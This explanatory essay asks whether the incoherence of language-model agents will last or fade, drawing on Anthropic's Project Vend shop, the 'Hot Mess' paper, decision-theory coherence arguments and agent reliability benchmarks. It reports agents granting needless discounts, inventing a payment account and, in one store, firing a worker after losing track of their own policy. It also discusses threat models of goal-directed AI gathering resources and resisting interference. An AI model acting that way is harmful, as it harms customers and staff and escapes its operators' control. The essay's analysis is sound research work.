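# Whether the incoherence of language-model agents is lasting or a closing capability gap

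## What does it mean to call a language-model agent incoherent?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions and the results return to it as input. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and, in a few experiments, run shops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, concluded from evidence from before December 2025 that agents had become more capable and reliable but still made basic errors. Some of these errors are inconsistent. An agent may complete a task on Monday and fail the identical task on Tuesday, or drop a plan it announced two days earlier. Researchers call this incoherence, and they disagree about whether it will last. The answer matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that pursues the wrong goal steadily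 and skillfully.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a discount, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on which word was drawn, so two conversations that were identical up to that point can end with opposite answers. Operators can remove most of this randomness by setting the software to always take the most likely token, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a result. Even with that setting, the agent may answer differently when a customer words the same request another way.

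On its own, a model only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In *Project Vend*, for example, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. They told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, in its opening instructions that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The scaffold let Claudius search the web, email a wholesaler, chat with customers and change prices, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

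A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A month of orders and messages would have exceeded it, so Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for keeping notes. The model itself did not change while the shop was open, so only text carried over from one week to the next: the instructions, the recent exchanges, and any notes the agent had written and later looked up. If a policy leaves the context window and nobody wrote it down, the agent no longer has it.

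Before it answers or acts, a current model usually works through the problem in a text written for itself, called a reasoning trace. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate existing text by predicting the next token. Developers then improve its reasoning traces with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result of a task. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores whether the code passes its tests or the answer is right, and training makes the token sequences that led to success more probable.

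Reinforcement learning changes, at least in part, what kind of system a language model is. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model before reinforcement learning as a dynamical system, meaning a process that moves from state to state without steering toward any particular end. Developers have to train it to act as an optimizer, a system whose steps serve some goal. This training is much easier for a coding problem with a test attached than for running a shop for a month, where the profit arrives after thousands of steps and is little help in identifying which of them were wise.

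### The dispute

The lasting-incoherence view holds that incoherence will persist, or even grow, as language-model agents become more capable. On this view, an agent is a long chain of sampled text inside a scaffold, and its "goal" is a sentence in the prompt that competes with every other sentence there. Its behavior is shallow, inconsistent and prompt-bound, meaning that it reacts to the latest request and does little unasked. Theories of goal-directed agents predict, for example, that an agent will gather resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any goal. Such theories fit badly if the agent has no stable goal, and greater intelligence need not supply one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the *Hot Mess* paper, pointed out that most work on misaligned AI assumes a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", while humans, apparently the smartest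 creatures, often undermine themselves and change objectives. In their summary of the 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues add that making such a system a coherent optimizer takes considerable effort, and that scale does not automatically make it easier. If this view is right, the failures to prepare for are more like industrial accidents than the deliberate pursuit of a harmful goal.

On the closing-gap view, the same behavior is a lack of reliability that more capable models and better engineering will fix. Agents are a new product, and most products are unreliable at first. A shopkeeper that cannot keep to a plan is worth little, so developers have a strong reason to fix the problem. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong in reply to Hägele and colleagues, makes this point about training in general. Optimizers may be rare among all possible dynamical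 systems, but so are systems that write grammatical English, and training found those because developers aimed for them. The same developers are now aiming for systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. Supporters of this view also cite rising time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that agents complete with a stated probability.

The shop offers evidence for both sides. Claudius lost money in its first month, and Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding. A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared after Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, gave it software for tracking customers and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The closing-gap view predicts this improvement, but the models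 and scaffold changed together, and the staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Some of the old weakness remained. The agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

Later ventures by Andon Labs look similarly mixed. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the company's account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reported that an experiment with a store run by another Claude-based agent, Luna, had highlighted agents' difficulty in acting without direct prompts, so the charge that agents are prompt-bound also arises in a working business.

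### Four things "coherence" can mean

These anecdotes show more than one kind of fault. People use "coherence" to mean at least four different properties, and an agent running a shop for a month can fail at each of them separately.

Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task or does a reworded version of it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes, and average over tasks. A task that the agent completes in five runs out of ten scores 0, one that it completes in nine scores 0.64, and one that it completes in all ten scores 1. A task that it fails all ten times also scores 1, because the formula measures repeatability, not success. They score separately whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order,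 and whether its accuracy survives a change of wording such as "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The shop can provide only a hypothetical example of this failure, because Anthropic ran that month only once. If thirty copies of the shop opened with the same stock and the same first customer, and fifteen agents granted the customer a discount while fifteen refused, run-to-run consistency on that request would be zero.

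A different property is the make-up of an agent's errors. Hägele and colleagues split error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance is the scatter of the attempts around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right price for a can of cola is $3. An agent that quotes $2 in every run has a squared error of 1, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that quotes $2 in half its runs and $4 in the other half also has a squared error of 1, but its average is exactly right, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A third agent that quotes $2.90 in half its runs and $3.10 in the other half has a hundredth of that squared error but still has an error-incoherence of 1, because the measure doesn't depend on how large or frequent the mistakes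 are.

In the real shop, the discounts look like bias, because customers repeatedly talked Claudius into them and the newer models showed the same tendency to please customers. The café's egg order is harder to classify. It might be a fluke of that week's sampling or an order the agent would place every time, and the only way to find out is to rerun the week.

Preference coherence is how far a model's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. An agent that would rather stock cola than crisps, crisps than chocolate, and chocolate than cola has no such ranking. A supplier who charged a small fee for each swap could trade it back to its original stock, leaving it with less money. The chief-executive agent, which Anthropic brought in partly to stop the giveaways, behaved somewhat similarly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store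 credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only some. It is hard to find a ranking that forbids the smaller loss and allows the larger one, unless the refunds answered more serious complaints, and Anthropic's totals do not show whether they did.

Choices that make no sense as profit-seeking may make sense as the pursuit of another goal. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led its agents to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that always put pleasing customers above profit would be a bad shopkeeper, but its preferences would be coherent. That reading still doesn't explain all of the behavior. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind, even though taking the order would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

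Goal persistence is how far an agent keeps pursuing its assigned goal over a long run and under distraction. An employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, the two agents were left to discuss strategy in their own channel and sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until better prompting eventually stopped this. Goal persistence was still a problem in August 2026, when Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, after losing track of a policy it had written itself.

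### Why evidence about one does not settle the others

Suppose all thirty copies of the shop abolish the discount codes in the second week and bring them back three days later. Run-to-run consistency is perfect and error-incoherence is zero, because every copy makes the same error, but every copy also shows the same poor goal persistence. Agents can also persist in a goal while acting inconsistently across runs. Thirty agents might all work for profit from the first day to the last, some by selling soft drinks and others by selling printed T-shirts.

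Likewise, an agent's errors do not always reveal its preferences. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. This was a serious mistake for a shop, but it served neither profit nor the customers, so it does not show which of the two the agent ranked higher.

The debate over *The Hot Mess of AI* centered on this kind of shift in meaning. Hägele and colleagues sampled models many times on fixed tasks and found that errors became more variable the longer the models reasoned or acted. The LessWrong critique argued that they defined incoherence as a share of error but drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded much of this in the comments. He wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they had studied. He also acknowledged that the paper had not studied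 other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. He stood by the findings but revised the blog post to clarify that the measure is separate from both the overall error rate and the self-consistency of successful runs. The paper's current text uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract has "incoherence".

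The point about errors within a single run matters most for the larger dispute. Each of the thirty agents could, by chance, settle on a wrong aim on its first morning and write it into its notes. One might hoard cash and let the shelves go empty, another might spend everything on metal cubes, and a third might work to make a single supplier rich. Error-incoherence would be high because the errors vary widely across the thirty shops, yet each agent would read its notes every morning and pursue the same wrong goal all month.

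## What reasons are there, before looking at data, to expect incoherence to last or to fade?

Arguments about whether capable machines will be coherent are older than language-model agents. Most concern preference coherence, for which decision theory has exact definitions. People have also used these arguments to predict reliable and persistent behavior, but not all of them support that prediction.

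### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits a cycle in an agent's preferences. Suppose a shopkeeping agent prefers cola to crisps, crisps to chocolate and chocolate to cola, and will pay $1 for each switch to something it prefers. It starts with a case of chocolate and $100. A supplier takes the chocolate and $1 in exchange for crisps, then the crisps and $1 for cola, then the cola and $1 for chocolate. The agent now has the chocolate it started with and $97. After 33 rounds it has $1. An agent that ranked cola first, crisps second and chocolate third would have stopped at the cola, having spent $2 to get its favourite.

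Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew a prediction about advanced AI from losses like this one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will keep the ones that perform best. A system that hands over money for nothing is not competent. Advanced systems will therefore have preferences that nobody can exploit in this way, and an agent with such preferences acts as if it maximizes expected utility:

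EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here u measures how much the agent wants the outcome of action a in state s, p is the probability the agent gives to that state, and the sum runs over all states. If ordering ice cream is worth 10 on a hot weekend and −4 on a cold one, and the two are equally likely, ordering has an expected utility of 3, and the agent will order unless another action has a higher expected utility.

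Whether incoherence lasts affects how strongly we should expect agents to gather resources. Grace (2022) explains why in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. An agent that always maximizes its utility function has a consistent reason to gather resources, at least for many utility functions, but an agent that merely tends to bring about some result does not.

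The argument does not establish that an agent nobody can exploit must maximize expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness requires that, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third option into both does not reverse its preference. Continuity requires, roughly, that it will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the chance of something better. The snack cycle shows only that an agent that breaks transitivity can be exploited.

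### Where the argument fails

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem connects exploitation to all four conditions, and that the link to completeness is weak. An agent might have no preference between $500 of profit and the goodwill of a regular customer, and still have none when the profit rises to $501. Its preferences are then incomplete, because an agent that was indifferent between the $500 and the goodwill would prefer the $501. Such an agent could trade $501 for the goodwill and then the goodwill for $500, losing a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can protect itself from this kind of loss, without maximizing any utility function, by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This requires it to remember what it turned down, which may be difficult for a language-model agent because earlier offers may have left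 its context window.

Continuity has a similar problem. As Bales points out, an agent might pay a cent to remove any risk of disaster, however small the risk. That may be foolish, but the payment does remove the risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true. Whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the action it takes after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The agent maximizes that function perfectly. So does a robot that only twitches on the floor, and so does the shopkeeper in the snack cycle, if it wanted crisps at ten o'clock, cola at eleven and chocolate at noon. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's list, makes the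 same point that coherence excludes no behavior and so cannot by itself imply the pursuit of goals. Shah does expect people to build goal-directed AI, but because of what they want from AI. The money pump argument gives no cause for worry without a similar premise about what the agent cares about.

Bales doubts the assumption that developers would remove exploitable preferences at all. A cycle in an agent's preferences does no damage until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Most exploitation works by other means, such as false information or bargaining power. The customers who talked Claudius into discounts did not need to find a cycle in its preferences. Effort spent on consistency also can't go toward other improvements, such as better financial forecasting, and exact maximization over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than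 any machine could supply.

Bales gives the example of a company board. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic, like the shopkeeper's. Companies face fierce competition and still let boards vote, presumably because the cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

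### What survives

These replies defeat the claim that advanced AI must be coherent, but not the weaker claim that something pushes it towards coherence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) answered Shah by separating what is possible from what is likely. A coherent agent could do nothing but twitch on the floor, but few agents that start out caring about money or points would end up doing that by making their preferences consistent. They would more probably want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them.

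Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences it actually has, even if an observer can invent others that would make its choices look coherent. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. The assistant may prefer that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently at each step, it is failing by its own standards. It may notice and correct itself, its developers may correct it, or a less wasteful rival may replace it.

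All three routes need someone or something to notice the waste and act on it. Grace writes that coherence arguments are "not going to fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She does not estimate how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Self-correction may not make an agent more coherent. In her 2022 list, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas and bananas to both oranges and pears, but it still prefers pears to apples. The new preferences are, in her words, "exactly as incoherent as the old" ones. She suspects that such failed repairs are less common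 than successful ones.

### The commercial argument

Commercial pressure on developers is the most likely force to correct incoherence in language-model agents. The LessWrong critique of the *Hot Mess* paper noted that the leading companies are already aiming for long and difficult work. A task that takes weeks requires coherence, because later actions have to build on earlier ones. Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives no reward to a run that repeats itself without finishing the task, and customers drop an agent that forgets what they asked for. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem or on a clever trader who exploits the agent's preferences. It also applies to run-to-run consistency and goal persistence, which the money-pump argument barely addresses.

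Commercial pressure to reduce failures is the best reason to expect incoherence to fade, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders sometimes draw. Developers want fewer failures and do not much care what kind remain. One of the *Hot Mess* co-authors made this point in reply to the critique, saying that companies push down total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. If an agent fails once in a thousand jobs, its customers will be about equally satisfied whether it fails the same way each time or in a new way.

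Grace raises a different objection, that customers want a system that gets a job done, which may not require anything close to a utility maximizer. She imagines a range of systems that starts with a thermostat, continues with a thermostat that also works the windows, and ends with one that buys research, influences the culture and runs a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful products could sit well short of that end. A machine built from a huge number of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to tidy it or tending to make itself more consistent. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

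She adds that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If maximizers with slightly wrong goals do great damage, milder versions will do less, but buyers will still have a reason to avoid them. The economy might then fill with systems that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, without doing the alarming things a single-minded profit maximizer would do.

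Grace's argument seems right for routine work and weaker elsewhere. Nobody can write down in advance the reflexes for curing a disease or designing a new chip, and an agent that does not search for new routes to the goal will not be much help with either. Grace herself expects the market to settle on more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers. Her argument is also about preference coherence rather than reliability. A house-tidying machine made of reflexes could be perfectly reliable, so commercial pressure could remove most of the faults seen in Anthropic's shop and still never produce a maximizer.

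### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay proposes that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He finds that most work on misaligned AI assumes the opposite, that AI will be supercoherent.

Apart from a small survey of researchers' impressions, he gives three reasons to expect incoherence to last. First, humans can be self-defeating, and cleverer humans are not clearly more consistent. Second, when language models misbehave, they almost always do something poorly thought out that depends on the wording of the prompt or the random draw of tokens, rather than pursue a clear goal in place of their instructions. Third, requiring everything a system does to serve one well-defined goal is very strict, and the requirement should get harder to meet as the system grows more complex.

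The most general argument that incoherence will last appeals to complexity. Bales similarly suggests that a more intelligent agent notices finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. An agent choosing among three snacks has 3 pairs to compare, while one choosing among a hundred has 4,950. But complexity can also improve control, as when an autopilot makes an airplane more complicated and helps it hold its course. The effect of complexity therefore depends on whether someone added the new parts to keep the system on course, which in turn depends on what developers reward.

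Some of the other reasons have held up better than others. Sohl-Dickstein described language models as they were in March 2023, before developers began using outcome-based reinforcement learning at scale to improve reasoning traces. The comparison with humans is suggestive, but developers train agents to complete tasks that someone else assigns, whereas nobody bred humans for that purpose.

Sohl-Dickstein lists several ways he could be wrong. Sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behavior and make themselves more coherent. Or observers might fail to understand clever creatures. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can follow fewer of its reasons. This second possibility is a serious concern because a simple system is easy to describe as pursuing one goal, while an agent that skillfully balances many goals can look incoherent from outside.

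He also concedes that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. He treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 400 while the fraction falls from a half to a quarter, effectiveness doubles from 50 to 100. This also matters for the commercial argument, because customers pay for effectiveness. A developer can increase it by making a model more capable without making it more coherent, at least until incoherence becomes too much of a problem on long tasks.

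### How rare are optimizers?

In 2026 Hägele and colleagues gave the hot mess theory a more mathematical basis. They start from the idea that a language model is a dynamical system until training makes it an optimizer. To guarantee steady progress toward a goal, developers must constrain how the system moves from state to state, and the number of constraints often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the state can vary. They add that systems that optimize one fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so the probability of picking one at random is zero.

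An agent that chooses at random is less likely to be consistent the more options it has. If it tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three products, the chance that its choices fit a consistent ranking is 3 in 4. With ten products, there are 45 pairs and so 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of choice. Only 10! of these (about 3.6 million) fit a consistent ranking, so the chance falls to about 1 in 9.7 million.

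An agent that always chooses the cheaper product makes perfectly consistent choices, whether there are ten products or ten thousand, provided that no two prices are equal. That rule can be written in one line, so the rarity of coherence among random systems is almost no evidence about how hard coherence is to build. The LessWrong critique made the same objection with its example of grammatical English.

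The *Hot Mess* co-author who replied agreed and said that this was the point, since nearly every interesting property is rare in this sense and developers almost always have to work hard to get it. This position is sensible but modest. It rules out that coherence comes automatically with intelligence, but leaves open whether developers will do the work and succeed. Hägele and colleagues write that a model must be trained both to optimize and to share human aims, and that it is unclear which will hold up better as models grow.

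### One model, many characters

Some alignment researchers doubt that preferences should be attributed to the language model itself. A model first learns to imitate text by millions of different people, so it has to be able to write like a cautious accountant, a pushy salesman or a villain in a novel, and the prompt largely determines which character appears. Inferring what the model wants from its output is then a bit like inferring what a theater company wants from its plays. A more capable model would portray each character better, but the characters would still have no reason to agree with one another.

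If this is right, preference coherence across prompts could stay low however capable models become. A particular agent could still be coherent, because users give a model a fixed set of instructions for each run, and a model that can play any character can play a single-minded one. For a shop owner, or for somebody worried about a dangerous agent, the important question is whether that character lasts until the job is done.

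Developers also try to reduce the number of characters a model plays. After the initial training, they teach it to behave as one assistant across very different prompts, and reinforcement learning rewards the same habits of finishing a task whatever voice the model adopts. Experiments are needed to show how deeply this training changes the model. On theoretical grounds alone, the argument from many characters supports expecting variation between prompts, but it is a weak reason to expect an agent to drift within a single run.

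### Coherence where training rewards it

Several of these arguments lead to an intermediate position, in which coherence rises where training rewards it and stays low elsewhere. Bales comes close to this position. He rejects the claim that advanced AI will avoid all exploitation, but suggests that development may push systems toward consistency mainly in the situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. An agent that negotiates with suppliers every day might lose its cyclic preferences over snacks but keep some over things that nobody ever offers it. Grace's pseudo-agents are also consistent with this position, since they pursue an aim consistently in the settings their designers had in mind but need not do so elsewhere.

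On this position, a model's coherence can vary from one kind of task to another, so it does not simply rise or fall with intelligence. A model could keep to a plan through two days of programming, where tests check its work, but fail to keep to one when running a café, where there are no such tests. Both sides of the dispute could then point to real agents that behave as they predicted.

The remaining disagreement is about how far training carries over from one kind of work to another. If practice on many kinds of long task teaches a model a general habit of checking its actions against its instructions, the closing-gap view will be right almost everywhere, including in jobs that no developer thought to train models for. If a model instead learns separate habits for separate kinds of work, incoherence will last wherever success is hard to score. Developers would then have to remove it one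 occupation at a time, and for shopkeeping they would first need a way to grade a month of work.

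## How consistent are agents across repeated attempts and reworded prompts?

Much of the evidence on run-to-run consistency comes from short tasks, such as a single customer-service conversation, because they are easier to grade than long ones, such as running a shop for a month. At the end of the conversation, the customer's order is either right or wrong, so researchers can run the same conversation many times and count the successes.

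### Counting repeated successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. Researchers average both over many tasks, and with k = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten programs and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as airline refunds, where an agent can't make several attempts and keep the best.

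Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent. Then:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The second figure changes if failures cluster on certain tasks. An agent that always completes 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten also has a 90% success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. If it always completes half the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the rest, pass^8 is about 58%. For a given success rate, pass^8 is lowest when every task is equally hard, so comparing the measured pass^8 with that minimum shows how strongly an agent's failures cluster.

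To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

### From τ-bench to τ-knowledge

Yao and colleagues developed their benchmark at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer, following instructions the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages included the information the customer needed.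 The simulated customer words things differently each time, so pass^k here covers variation in the customer's phrasing as well as in the agent.

GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. That is poor for a shop, but it would have been only 2% if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent. GPT-4o's failures were therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks, and it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Benchmark errors can add to this clustering, since an agent that does the right thing will fail every time if the answer key is wrong. A later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

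Researchers have since made the tests harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, and found that agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone. The best models now complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which describes a newer banking test. Some of the rise in scores may come from corrections to faulty tasks, which Sierra incorporated in *τ³-Bench*.

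The bank's agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of these tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Dividing pass^4 by the first-attempt rate gives the chance that an agent that completes a task once will also complete it on the next three attempts, which was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5.

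The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because a higher success rate raises pass^4 even if nothing else about the agent changes. Sierra also ran GPT-5.5 with more reasoning and a wider choice of search tools. Sierra noted that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent across repeated trials, so a higher success rate does not always mean greater consistency. After one success, even GPT-5.5 had a 45% chance of failing at least once in the next three attempts.

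### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton tried to answer this by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results;
- robustness, or whether performance survives rewording, faulty tools and changed data formats;
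- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

They average the first three into an overall score and report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an assistant answers questions by browsing the web and handling files. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely token, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these results.

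They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

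The detailed scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, look somewhat better than this summary. The four most accurate agents, which complete 75% to 80% of tasks, also have the highest outcome consistency, at 0.81 to 0.87. All the others score between 0.55 and 0.73, except the least accurate agent, which completes only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently.

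These scores are easier to judge as shares of tasks. With five runs each, a score of 0.69 means that between 32% and 48% of tasks had mixed results, some runs succeeding and others failing. At 0.85 the share is between 16% and 23%. The best agents are therefore about twice as good in this respect as a typical weaker one, but they still give mixed results on roughly one task in five. (An early draft of the study gave a task zero for any mixed result, even four successes out of five, which made agents look less consistent than they were.)

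The apparent size of the overall gain also depends on the scale. The overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. But reliability had less room to rise, because even weak agents mostly cope with faulty tools. The distance from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.13.

Supporters of the closing-gap view could object that reliability is not a separate problem, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Both points seem right. Inconsistency on a fixed set of tasks should shrink as models approach perfect accuracy, but it should reappear when the same models attempt harder tasks.

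The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. It did not test the specialized scaffolds that developers sell for programming, which engineering may have made more reliable. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

### Reworded prompts

Repeating an identical task does not test how sensitive an agent is to changes in its prompt, the trait for which prompt-bound agents are named. Researchers noticed early that a language model's answers could depend on trivial details of its prompt, and *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) made the problem widely known. Spurious features, such as formatting, style or the order of the options, do not change what the prompt means. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness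 of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) contrasts them with causal features, which do affect the meaning and which a model should notice.

To test whether agents are thrown off by rewording that shouldn't matter, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. Most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. They think this is because a customer-service task has few valid sequences of actions, so an agent that reads it slightly differently still reaches the same result. On the open web, a different reading can start a different search, and the misunderstanding grows with each step.

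The newest models were modestly more robust to rewording than older ones, but accuracy is a poor predictor of this robustness. Robustness scores on the Princeton dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96. The highest-scoring agent completes only half its tasks, while the four most accurate agents score between 0.84 and 0.90. Because the score is a ratio, it may also hide some sensitivity to rewording. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its score is still 1.

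### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The tasks included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. One task asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but the melting is listed last, and a model that answers before it is revealed will get three.

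Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. When models received the instruction in parts instead of all at once, their average performance fell by 39%. Aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score across runs, fell by only 16%, but unreliability, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, rose by 112%. For the same instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one averaged about 50 points out of 100.

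Rewording the instructions caused little of the drop in performance. When Laban and colleagues listed all the pieces of an instruction in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance on average. Three of the smaller models kept only 87% to 92%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing, so rewording affected stronger models less. But when the same pieces came in separate messages, every model lost between about a third and a half of its performance, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to produce the effect.

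Always taking the most likely token, to remove randomness, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3 when it received complete instructions, but only from 41 to 32 when it received them in pieces. The simulated user still varied its wording, and a small difference early in a conversation can lead a model to a different first answer, on which it then relies too heavily.

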